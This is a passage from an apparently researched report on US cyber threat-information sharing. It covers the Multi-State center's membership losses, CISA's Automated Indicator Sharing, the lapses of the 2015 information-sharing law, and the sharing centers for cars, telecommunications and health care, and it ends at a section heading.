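The new budgets seem to have brought in few new states. The June count included 15 states with statewide memberships, and NACo put the number at 16 on November 3, 2026. Other counts conflict, probably because some include territories or unfinished agreements. Vermont's membership appeared on the nonprofit's website in late July as the 13th state purchase, but Route Fifty had listed Vermont in February among 16 states and territories that had paid or were close to paying. The June total of 5,618 seems to be the latest full count.

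Renewals will be more informative than first purchases, because members will by then have had a year or more to judge the service and plan for the cost. Kansas's statewide cover ran to the end of September 2026, and Texas's to November 5. Organizations that took the early 18-month offer will come up for renewal between late December 2026 and the end of February 2027. They signed up before they had to, so they are probably among the keenest members, and losing many of them would be a much worse sign than the initial loss of members. Hardship waivers cover only the first year.

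The nonprofit is trying to give members reasons to stay. It set up an interim board of members to help govern the center, and in September 2026 it announced a pilot in which state and local bodies will use OpenAI's technology to find and fix security weaknesses.

### Did the warnings get worse?

The center lost 70% of its members, but the nonprofit judged the effect on its intelligence "minimal overall and in some aspects actually positive". Gilligan said in June 2026 that the information was as good as before.

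The equipment counts give this some support. The nonprofit had more than 1,100 Albert sensors on government networks before the latest losses and nearly 1,100 in June 2026. It also collected data from about 400,000 computers and other devices that run its security software. Cybersecurity Dive reported slight declines in both. Members had bought more than 900 of the sensors, so much of the center's data came from governments that had already paid for security. Most of the governments that left probably had no sensor.

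But the June figures may have been too early to show the full loss. The nonprofit honors existing contracts for paid services and requires membership only at renewal, so a county could leave the center and keep its sensor until its contract ended. Some members also had federally funded device protection, which the nonprofit guaranteed only until September 30, 2026. A count from 2027 would be a better measure of the loss.

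Warnings also come from people, such as a clerk who reports a convincing fake invoice that sensors may miss. The nonprofit's assessment does not include counts of member submissions from before and after the change. Its statement that Albert detected 18% more incidents in 2025 does not help much, because membership was free for most of that year and the increase could reflect more attacks or better detection rules.

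The nonprofit admits that staff cuts hurt its analysis at first, but says automation and a near end to federal requests for help with joint reports have since made up for them. The drop in requests benefits the center's members but may leave other governments with less, if CISA's own products relied on that help as heavily as the nonprofit claims.

The center makes a stronger case about the federal data it had dropped. In a 2024 review of its sources, it removed several, including some federal ones that supplied over 35% of the data its analysts took in. On average, less than 2% of that data was both unique and fit to share. This suggests that a center can lose a large amount of data without losing much useful information. But the review took place before the funding cut, so it isn't evidence of the cut's effects.

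The nonprofit's best example of speed comes from March 2026, after war began between the United States and Iran. A call on March 3 drew nearly 3,700 participants. The next day, the nonprofit's staff identified possible targets of Iran-linked hackers and warned 57 organizations in under an hour, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community*. But the nonprofit chose this example itself, and it does not say how many of the 57 were vulnerable or acted on the warning.

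Fewer governments now receive the center's warnings in time, even if the warnings are as good as before. An intruder in the network of a town that left the center may go unnoticed for longer, and the center may never learn the intruder's method.

### Two ways to bring federal money back

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced a bill on June 8, 2026 to make membership free again. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (2026) would give the center $50 million a year from fiscal year 2027, almost twice its 2025 appropriation. In return, the center would have to admit every eligible government that applied, seek out those with small budgets or no security staff, keep sharing data with CISA and the FBI, and report its membership to Congress each year.

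The Senate sent the bill to its homeland security committee, which has apparently not acted on it. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, and a month later NACo still described the center as having lost all its federal funding. Free membership would probably bring back many former members. The reporting rule would be more useful if it also covered how many members read the alerts and how many sent any in, since the evidence from Texas suggests that price is only part of the problem.

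On June 16, 2026, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles the cybersecurity grants, said that state and local governments could spend them on individual services from the center, according to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*. It still excluded membership fees that cover a bundle of services, because it could not tell whether each service's price was reasonable. The nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security, said it would look for a way around this with its new member board. By mid-October it was announcing that grants could pay for membership too, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

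That removes, perhaps only temporarily, one of the main obstacles to reading the membership figures as a measure of demand. The August 2025 funding notice covered the fourth and final year of the state and local grant program. In November 2026, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew it, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

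## The US government's free automated exchange

The Multi-State center lost 70% of its members after it began charging. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA has run since 2016, has always been free, yet it lost 65% of its participants between 2020 and 2024. AIS also removes most of the other obstacles that economists and the Swiss survey identified. Software sends the reports, so staff spend little time on each one. CISA withholds the sender's name, and the 2015 Act protects the sender from some lawsuits. If price, effort and legal risk were the main reasons firms hold back, AIS should have little trouble getting them to share.

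### How an indicator gets in and out

Almost any organization may join, including companies, federal agencies, state and local governments, and foreign governments and firms, according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)*. ISACs may join and pass the indicators on to their members. Some companies receive them through a commercial security product.

Joining is free but takes some work. A new participant agrees to terms of use, installs software that supports the TAXII standard, obtains a digital certificate that proves its identity, signs a second agreement about the connection and gives CISA the internet address it will connect from. CISA can supply free software, but the participant may have to buy the certificate. These steps are minor for a large bank but probably deter some town utilities.

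Suppose the Ohio bank whose clerk fell for a fake login page takes part. Its software sends CISA the page's address in a STIX record. CISA's software checks the record for personal information, such as the clerk's e-mail address, and passes doubtful records to a human reviewer. CISA removes the bank's name, unless the bank has agreed to disclose it, and adds a score for its opinion of the indicator. Other participants' software then collects the record, and each participant decides which scores are good enough to act on. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes these steps.

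Unlike FS-ISAC, whose staff review each report first, CISA passes on everything it receives in real time, so participants have to rely on the score to catch mistakes.

CISA sorts the indicators into three collections. All participants can use the public collection, which held about 5.0 million indicators in 2024. The federal collection, with 5.3 million, is for agencies that have signed a sharing agreement with one another. The smallest collection is for companies and other non-federal bodies that sign a further agreement to join CISA's Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program. It received 6,151 indicators in 2024, less than half as many as in 2023.

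### What the inspector general counted

The 2015 Act required inspectors general to report on this kind of sharing every two years, so AIS has a better public record than any ISAC. The indicator totals below also count what the Act calls "defensive measures," such as a filter rule that blocks a malicious message.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
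|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators has depended mostly on one large contributor at a time. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part in 2022, and the federal collection shrank by 99%. In March 2024 a cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on data from its customers. That year it added more than 4 million indicators to each of the two big collections, 89% of the public one and 83% of the federal one.

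Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, a modest rise on the year before. The headline figure of 10.3 million is also too high as a count of different indicators, because it adds the three collections together and the company's data apparently appears in two of them. The true number may be little more than half that.

DHS OIG does not report how many participants sent anything. CISA officials named four federal contributors: the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency, and Customs and Border Protection, which is part of DHS. In January 2016 the White House had told federal departments to participate actively and to set aside resources for it. Eight years later only 18 agencies were connected, down from a peak of 52, although others received the data indirectly through another CISA service. Officials still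 listed a lack of dedicated funding among the barriers, and the order evidently did not achieve much without it.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. The federal government was spending about $1,450 per member on the Multi-State center when it cut that funding. Some AIS participants are ISACs that may represent hundreds of organizations, as the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop noted, so the comparison is unfair to AIS. To calculate a better figure, CISA would need to know how many organizations ultimately use the data.

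The inspector general's staff also asked 135 participants what they thought of AIS. Ten replied, all private organizations, and those interviewed called it useful and effective. None of the 25 federal bodies replied. The list of 135 was longer than the list of participants in 2024, so it probably included some that had already left. Former participants had little reason to answer, and the ten organizations that replied were probably among the most satisfied users.

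### Why participants left or stayed silent

DHS OIG blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. It had recommended a recruitment strategy in its 2024 review, but CISA had not finished the work a year later. In the same review, DHS OIG also attributed the program's troubles to security concerns about CISA itself, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

Poor recruitment does not easily explain the loss of half the participants in 2021. The fall from 135 to 88 in 2023 may have happened because CISA shut down the old version of AIS that May, which would have removed any participant that had not moved to the new one. Moving was sometimes difficult because security vendors have been slow to support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII. An agency may receive an indicator and still be unable to load it into its firewall.

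Participants also told CISA that they could cope with the volume of indicators if they could sort them. Some security devices can hold only a limited number, so their owners want the ones most likely to affect them. A hospital that receives an address reported as hostile, with no category attached, cannot tell whether the attacker is after hospitals, banks or everybody. CISA's score helps it judge whether the address is really hostile, but not who the target is. Some organizations therefore prefer smaller data sets made for their own sector, which AIS does not offer.

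Sharing within one sector is an advantage for ISACs, which know their members' business. It also limits what goes into Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), because some agencies have rules that let them share only within their own sector. Others will share with fellow agencies but not with the public collection. Some did not want to spend staff time preparing what they knew for outsiders, and a few said they had nothing new to offer.

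Those answers suggest that sharing still takes work even when software does the sending, because somebody has to decide what is worth sending and whether it is safe to release. The rules of AIS give participants no reason to do that work, since contributing is voluntary and they can use the collections without adding to them. They therefore have the same reason to withhold information as the eight firms in the earlier example.

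CISA has also tried sharing classified indicators, which should be harder to find elsewhere. In 2023 it passed 2,315 of them to a small number of critical infrastructure companies, then closed the program that December after concluding that its successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. The electricity sector's CRISP program still checks its members' traffic against classified signatures, and the utilities that pay for it could reasonably ask why it is worth the cost when CISA's program was not.

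### An unfinished decision

In September 2025 DHS OIG recommended that CISA weigh the costs and benefits of AIS and decide whether to keep it. CISA agreed and said it expected to finish by June 30, 2026. It does not appear to have published a result. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA had already said it would keep AIS online if the 2015 Act lapsed.

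In October 2026 CISA adopted a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The review could settle the future of AIS or delay that decision by another year. CISA was rebuilding after staff cuts at the time, and officials had told the inspector general that their decision on AIS would depend on available resources and leaders' priorities.

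If AIS survives, officials plan to fold it into a larger system, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, which would combine government data with commercial feeds. They say the new system will target particular groups with more relevant indicators. That would address the participants' main complaint, but CISA's leaders had not approved an outline of the plan when the inspector general's staff finished their work.

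### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act covers much more than AIS. It applies to companies that share threat indicators and defensive measures with one another as well as with the government, so a report to an ISAC can qualify. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over monitoring its own systems, defending them and sharing what it finds. It also gets an antitrust exemption, and journalists cannot use freedom of information laws to obtain what it shares, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains. The company also keeps its legal privilege over documents it shares under the Act, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy. This matters when a firm's lawyers have helped to investigate a break-in.

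Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force after a first short renewal |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force after a second short renewal |
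| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a September funding bill |

The dates of the lapses come from CISA's guidance, as quoted in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), an article on the small news blog Bureaucracy Times. The February renewal was retroactive to September 30, 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law firm's note. If so, companies that shared data during the gaps are protected, but they could not have counted on that at the time.

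As of December 5, 2026, the Act is due to expire in six days. The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long-term extension to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to CISA's past work on disinformation, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same initials. Peters has sponsored a ten-year extension without conditions, which senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want.

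In July the House passed an annual defense bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate's version has no such provision. On November 1, 35 business groups wrote to the negotiators to ask them to keep the extension (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Democrats won both chambers that week (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), so Paul will lose the chair when the new Congress meets in January. Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored his bill. The Act could still lapse for a third time in December, but the prospects for renewal in 2027 have improved.

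### Did firms share less when the Act lapsed?

The business groups argued that the speed at which defenders share information depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. The little evidence available from the lapses does not support the strongest version of that claim. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had no reason to play down the damage, but he told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal.

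He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged other organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Companies that already exchange data have contracts, habits and trusted colleagues, and their lawyers approved the arrangement long ago. A company that has never shared needs its lawyers' approval first, and they are less likely to give it if the protection may expire within weeks. It is hard to count the firms that stayed out for this reason.

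Daniel's impression is one person's, and it comes from a group of companies unusually committed to sharing. CISA could offer better evidence from AIS, since its officials had expected the number of indicators to fall if the Act expired. But the yearly totals DHS OIG published stop at 2024. Monthly figures for late 2025 would also be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown that could have reduced sharing by itself. The Act required reviews every two years only through September 30, 2025, so later figures may never appear unless the renewals extended that requirement.

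A renewed Act may also need new definitions. Daniel said he could make a good argument that the present ones cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would still add terms such as distillation attacks, in which somebody collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO reported in November 2026 that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily.

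### ANCHOR-CI and the missing protection

Besides sharing indicators with the government, executives need to discuss questions such as what would happen to hospitals if a regional water system failed. For nearly two decades they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which brought together councils of companies from each sector and councils of officials. DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* recounts. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that companies felt blindsided and that many lost access to threat information and support they relied on.

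DHS announced a replacement for CIPAC in a notice due for publication on July 1, 2026. CISA manages the new body, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which has councils for individual sectors, regions, industry and dangers that affect multiple sectors. The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, points out that the companies' councils chose their own representatives under CIPAC, whereas CISA now approves members and can appoint more. Companies may speak less freely about the government's failings when the government decides who the members are.

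The new body is exempt from the law that opens federal advisory meetings to the public, so its meetings can be as private as CIPAC's were. CIPAC had the same exemption under the charter that DHS (2023) published, although CyberScoop described the exemption as a key difference between the two bodies.

Industry objects that DHS left liability protection out of ANCHOR-CI. CIPAC's participants had that protection, which let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory risk, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said industry leaders had counted on it when they spoke candidly about weaknesses. Before DHS published its plan, Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that the protection was critical to open dialogue,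 CyberScoop reported.

The 2015 Act probably fills only part of the gap. While it is in force, it covers an executive who tells a council which address an attacker used. It less clearly covers one who explains why her company's backup system failed or how long its customers could go without water, because neither is obviously an indicator or a defensive measure. Her lawyers may well advise her not to discuss these things.

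Jennifer Lyn Walker, who directs cyber defense at the water sector's center, said the missing protection and the council's limited term were concerning, but she hoped the new council would revive the old cooperation. Smart Cities Dive reported that DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can renew it without limit. DHS, which abolished ANCHOR-CI's predecessor, CIPAC, will therefore have to decide by mid-2028 whether to keep the new council.

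## Cars, telecommunications and health

The executives who met under CIPAC wanted legal protection because they were discussing their own companies' weaknesses as well as attackers' methods. The problem is more serious for carmakers, since the most useful thing one of them can tell another may be that a car it has already sold is dangerous. Telephone companies face a different difficulty, because the federal government runs their original center. In health care, most organizations are too small to employ a security analyst.

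| Center | Began | Members | Who pays | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-ISAC | 2015 | Vehicle makers and their suppliers | Members | Board drawn from member companies |
| Communications ISAC | 1984, an ISAC since 2000 | More than 60 companies and 11 federal agencies | Mainly the government; companies cover their own staff | CISA |
| C2 ISAC | 2026 | Eight large carriers | Presumably the members | Security chiefs of the eight |
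| Health-ISAC | 2010 | Roughly 1,000 organizations in the mid-2020s | Members' dues and other revenue | Board drawn from members |

### Carmakers and flaws in their own products

The US highway safety agency, NHTSA, can order recalls, but it also wanted carmakers to have a sharing center and published the study by McCarthy and colleagues to encourage one. The study listed 15 reported incidents from 2010 to 2013, most involving thieves or owners tinkering with their own cars. In one, a former employee used a remote immobilization system to disable more than 100 cars. In another, a flaw in two Wi-Fi chips could cut off the wireless connection in phones and in the Ford Edge. Ford had no special knowledge of that flaw, and any other carmaker using the chips would have had the same problem.

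A much more serious case came in July 2015, shortly before the center began operating. Two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a reporter for Wired drove it on a highway in St. Louis. The car's entertainment system had a cellular connection through Sprint and accepted commands from other devices on Sprint's network without a password. Through that system, the researchers rewrote the software on a nearby chip that could send messages on the car's internal network, which let them imitate the car's controls. They cut the power from the engine to the wheels on the highway and later disabled the brakes at low speed.

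Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days after Wired published the story. Sprint also blocked the connection on its network, which protected cars whose owners never installed the update.

Harman, which made the entertainment system, also supplied other carmakers. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether their cars had the same weakness, and closed it in January 2016 without finding it elsewhere. A sharing center could have asked Harman's customers much earlier. Fiat Chrysler reportedly told NHTSA that it had learned of the open connection in January 2014, 18 months before the recall. Its rivals would have wanted to know then, even if their own cars turned out not to have the weakness.

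Much of the reluctance comes from the law. Once a carmaker determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. NHTSA publishes the notice, and the company must tell owners and repair the cars for free. Rivals can read the notice too, so a warning through a sharing center is most useful before the company makes that determination, while its engineers are still working out how serious the flaw is.

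That is also when the company's lawyers least want a written account. Suppose an engineer tells the center in March that a flaw might affect the brakes, and the company announces a recall in September. NHTSA or an injured driver could use the March message to argue that the company had known for six months. Penalties can be large. Two days after the Jeep recall, NHTSA announced a penalty of up to $105 million against Fiat Chrysler for mishandling 23 earlier recalls. Jeep owners also sued, claiming they had overpaid for cars that hackers could attack. No such attack was known outside a demonstration, but the case lasted about seven years before an appeals court ruled against the owners in 2022.

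The 2015 Act helps somewhat because its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so its limits on enforcement apply to them too. But companies must still report defects. NHTSA works with Auto-ISAC but is not a member, so it sees what the law requires companies to send it, such as defect notices and regular figures on injuries and warranty claims, without seeing any earlier discussion among members.

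Carmakers founded Auto-ISAC in 2015 and soon admitted suppliers. The group covers makers of light and heavy vehicles, their suppliers and the commercial vehicle sector, according to the National Council of ISACs. Auto-ISAC has said that its members account for more than 99% of the light vehicles on North American roads, a much larger share of its industry than FS-ISAC could claim by number of firms. The group began publishing guides to good security practice in 2016.

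Members can share information about outside attacks, such as a new device that thieves use to unlock cars, with little legal risk. They can also share flaws in a supplier's component fairly easily, because several of them may have bought it and none designed it. Having suppliers as members helps, since they know which other carmakers use the part, though a carmaker may be less frank about a supplier that can read what it shares. One small center said in a 2013 survey, reprinted by McCarthy and colleagues, that its board considers whether admitting an applicant would hurt trust.

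Flaws in a carmaker's own design are much harder to share anonymously, because removing the company's name from a report does little to hide its identity if only one company sells a car that works that way. There is apparently no public case of a carmaker using Auto-ISAC to tell rivals about such a flaw before a recall. Members would keep such a case confidential, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence of how often this happens.

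Aircraft makers began with a different arrangement, in which their regulator took part. Boeing started planning an aviation center in 2012, and McCarthy and colleagues list its rivals Airbus, Bombardier and Embraer among the participants, along with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies their planes. An aircraft maker that takes part must be willing to discuss weaknesses in front of the agency, which is easier if the company expects to have to report them anyway.

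A carmaker that reports a flaw may be disclosing a danger in a product it has sold to a million people. By contrast, a bank that reports a phishing e-mail is a victim, and even a utility that broke a security rule has usually harmed mainly itself and its own customers. Anonymity and antitrust protection, which FS-ISAC relies on heavily, do little to help a carmaker in that position. A center for companies that make products needs some agreement about what happens between the first suspicion of a flaw and the official report.

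### Telephone companies and a government host

The telephone industry's center was 16 years old when it became an ISAC. Companies and officials began discussing it in 1982, and it opened on January 3, 1984, at the time of AT&T's breakup. Before the breakup, the government could call one company when it needed a line restored in an emergency. According to CISA's *National Coordinating Center for Communications*, the companies were the first to recommend a joint center.

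The National Communications System, a federal body, operated and staffed the telecommunications center, according to its *Guide to Understanding the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications* (2001). Seven companies, including AT&T, Verizon and WorldCom, regularly had representatives there, as did the Defense, Justice and State Departments and the General Services Administration. Eight other industry members took part remotely, along with four agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers.

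The coordinating center tested the reporting of computer attacks for 120 days in 1998 and then made it a permanent task. The sharing center was a function within the coordinating center. Government and industry shared the costs, so the number of members depended partly on the government's resources for running the center.

This arrangement suits physical emergencies. During the winter storm that cut off power in Texas in February 2021, CISA helped carriers get generators and diesel fuel, according to GAO. A private group of carriers would have found it harder to coordinate federal help. By 2014 the center's members included 95% of landline providers and 90% of wireless providers, according to National Council of ISACs figures cited by McCarthy and colleagues.

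There is less evidence that it worked well against computer attacks. In *Moving Security Forward* (2020), the industry's own Communications Sector Coordinating Council credited weekly meetings with substantially improving its ability to respond and recover, but that passage gives no measurements. GAO found in November 2021 that CISA had not assessed whether its support for the sector was effective or worked out which kinds of companies benefited most, and that it was still using a sector plan from 2015. CISA and the industry finished a new plan in 2025. GAO closed its recommendation on effectiveness after receiving documents in August 2026 that showed CISA surveying companies about the value, quality and timeliness of its products. The surveys are an improvement, but companies that are satisfied with the products may still have missed intrusions.

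In 2024 investigators discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into major carriers. IT Brew's *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC* puts the number of providers at nine. The hackers took call records, listened to some targets' live calls and got into the carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Their targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and associates of Kamala Harris, MeriTalk reported. China denied responsibility. The FBI says the intrusions began in 2019 or earlier, and as of May 2026 there was no clear public sign that the carriers had completely removed the hackers, according to Washington Technology's *Telecom firms form new cyber information-sharing group* (2026).

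The carriers' center was therefore operating for about five years while the hackers were inside some of its members' networks. This alone does not show that the center failed, because companies cannot share what they have not noticed. But Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that carriers had been holding back information about activity that looked minor but was "actually tethered to bigger activity". He said that some companies hesitated to share sensitive data through the center because it was inside the government, and that messages officials would see needed more review.

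On May 19, 2026, eight companies announced a private center, the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or C2 ISAC. The founders are AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, the cable companies Comcast, Charter and Cox, and the network operators Lumen and Zayo. Each company's security chief sits on the board, and AT&T's Rich Baich is its first chair. Valerie Moon, a former FBI and CISA official, runs the center day to day. The center was expected to start operating in June, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026).

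Government agencies cannot take part in the new center's discussions. Members plan to talk freely among themselves and then pass the useful parts to officials, either directly or through the old center. All eight members will also stay in the old center, which will continue to handle physical hazards.

The founders give somewhat different reasons for the change. Clancy stressed the government's presence in the old center and said that responding to Salt Typhoon had increased the need for companies to work together directly. Baich told IT Brew that the old center's focus was too broad, and said in Fierce Network's *Big 3 join cable in new cybersecurity collaboration* that no single event had prompted the new one. Work on it began more than a year before the announcement, and it helped that Baich and Clancy knew each other from their years in finance. The government was also becoming less able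 to act as host. ASIS International's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* cites a report that CISA had laid off almost all the staff of the division that handled its partnerships with industry.

Carriers may also prefer privacy because a company fighting new rules has an interest in keeping its weaknesses from officials. The digital rights group EPIC (2025) opposed an industry attempt that February to remove security obligations to the FCC after Salt Typhoon. Clancy's account is still probably right in substance, because it is embarrassing for a security chief to admit and he had easier ways to promote the new center.

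Clancy's best example of useful sharing concerns SIM boxes, devices that criminals use to send spam calls and messages that are hard to block. T-Mobile worked out how to recognize them and told other carriers, which then found and blocked boxes on their own networks. One carrier may see the box while the computer that controls it is on a rival's network, so neither can understand the operation alone. The carriers shared this information through the existing center and direct contacts between companies, which suggests that government hosting did not stop all sharing. Government hosting seems to have mattered most for early, uncertain reports.

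C2 ISAC's founders are all large companies. Clancy said the center would not be fully effective until it had more members, but the founders had set no timetable for admitting them. In January 2026 the FCC warned about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized communications companies, some of which had lost access to critical files. Small broadband providers have a separate center, which ran a conference and several webcasts in 2022 (Communications Sector Coordinating Council, 2023). The sector therefore has at least three centers, divided by company size and closeness to government, and some warnings will have to pass between them. The eight carriers have gained candor partly by excluding others, as the large banks did when they formed a smaller group inside FS-ISAC.

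Better sharing would also not solve the carriers' older problem. Their networks combine equipment from decades of mergers, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that nobody can easily examine all of it. An alert that describes an attacker's method helps only if the company can find the machines it applies to.

Utilities worry about NERC's presence because it can fine them. CISA cannot fine carriers for poor security, yet Clancy says its involvement still made carriers more cautious. Even if a center is separate from the enforcer, companies may therefore hold back their earliest and least certain reports when any officials are reading them.

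### Hospitals, clinics and alerts they can use

Health-ISAC began in 2010 as the National Health ISAC. Its president, Denise Anderson, also chairs the National Council of ISACs. She told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Health-ISAC, like most centers, gets its money from members' dues and other revenue.

The health sector's information sharing and analysis center has roughly 1,000 members, about one for every six of the 6,100 or so hospitals in the United States. The share of hospitals it covers could be higher than one in six, because many hospitals belong to chains and one membership can cover a whole chain. The largest chain has nearly 200 hospitals. The share could also be lower, because the members include drug companies, insurers, device makers and organizations in other countries. Few small clinics are likely to be members. About 1,400 federally supported health centers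 treat patients at more than 15,000 sites, and there are also many thousands of private doctors' practices.

The attack on Change Healthcare in 2024 tested what a center could do for such a sector. Change, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between insurers and hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. On February 12, criminals used a stolen password to log in to one of its remote access pages, which did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they launched ransomware, software that scrambles files so that the owner will pay to get them back, and Change disconnected its systems. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the company had paid a $22 million ransom.

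The damage reached organizations that had done nothing wrong. The American Hospital Association surveyed its members that March, and of the nearly 1,000 hospitals that replied, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment. Doctors' practices had smaller reserves. In an American Medical Association survey, 80% of those that responded had lost revenue from unpaid claims, and 55% had used personal funds to cover expenses. Practices in trouble were probably more likely to answer, but the harm was clearly widespread.

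Another warning from Health-ISAC could have done little to prevent this. Security specialists had recommended a second proof of identity for remote access for years, and the electricity center gave the same advice in its 2016 analysis of the Ukrainian blackout. Change was a subsidiary of one of the largest companies in the country and could afford the protection. A center can repeat advice, but it cannot inspect a member's systems or require repairs. Change's customers could not see the unprotected page.

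Trade press reported that, after the attack, the center sent members a bulletin linking the break-in to a newly discovered flaw in ScreenConnect, a remote support program, based on information from a security company. Witty's later testimony about the stolen password pointed to a different cause. The bulletin may still have helped, since the flaw was real and criminals were using it elsewhere. Warning members quickly risks getting the cause wrong, but waiting for Witty's account of the Change attack would have taken more than two months.

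The cause made no difference to a practice with three doctors, which had no way to search its network for signs of the intruders and whose immediate problem was unpaid claims. It needed to know whether its connection to Change was safe, which other company could handle its claims and how long its money had to last. The American Hospital Association gave some of this advice early, when it urged hospitals to consider disconnecting from the affected systems. Trade associations and insurers could give such advice because they already had regular contact with their members and customers.

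Small organizations can use some kinds of alerts, however. McCarthy and colleagues suggested that members describe their systems and interests in a profile, so that a center sends them only relevant warnings. Health-ISAC goes further with what it calls targeted alerts. Its staff look for health organizations with vulnerable equipment exposed to the internet and contact them directly, including some that are not members. A clinic without logs or analysts can act on a message such as "Your remote access device has a known flaw, and here is the update", because the manager can forward it to whoever looks after the computers.

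It may be better to send alerts to whoever looks after a clinic's computers. Many clinics rely on an outside contractor or on the company that supplies their electronic records. A contractor that joined a center could protect hundreds of clinics without any of them reading an alert. The standard AMBER label would also let it warn them directly, but FS-ISAC's stricter version would not. A center that wants to reach small organizations through their suppliers therefore needs rules that let suppliers share warnings with their clients.

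Finance and electricity also have small members that lack staff, and a credit union may leave an alert unread for a week. The Change attack also showed a limit of alerts, because even a clinic that followed every one perfectly would have lost its income. When a whole sector depends on one supplier, that supplier's customers need a fallback more than a list of hostile addresses, and preparing a fallback takes months.

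## What shared threat data is worth: the measurements

An alert about a flaw in a clinic's own equipment is worth more to the clinic than a list of 40 hostile addresses, even if every address is correct. The value of an indicator depends on whether it is new and relevant to the member that receives it, whether it is accurate and timely, and whether anybody acts on it.

Suppose a center sends a bank 1,000 indicators in a month. The bank's security products already recognize 800 of them, so 200 (20%) are new. Only 20 of the new ones (10%) concern the bank, because the rest involve software it does not run or criminals who go after other targets. Half of those 20 arrive after the attack, which leaves 10 that can help.

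Those 10 indicators may repay the bank's dues if one of them stops a ransomware attack, but others on the list can do harm. If 1% of the 1,000 are wrong and point to legitimate services, such as a payroll company's website, a bank that blocks the whole list automatically will lose 10 of those services to stop 10 attacks. Doubling the number of indicators doubles both the harm and the benefit. If the center could pick out the 20 that are new and relevant, the bank would get the same protection from a fiftieth of the list.

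Published totals usually count the indicators shared, not how many were new to recipients. AIS, the US government's automated exchange, shared 10.3 million indicators in 2024, but that total includes any that participants had already blocked.

### The pandemic volunteers

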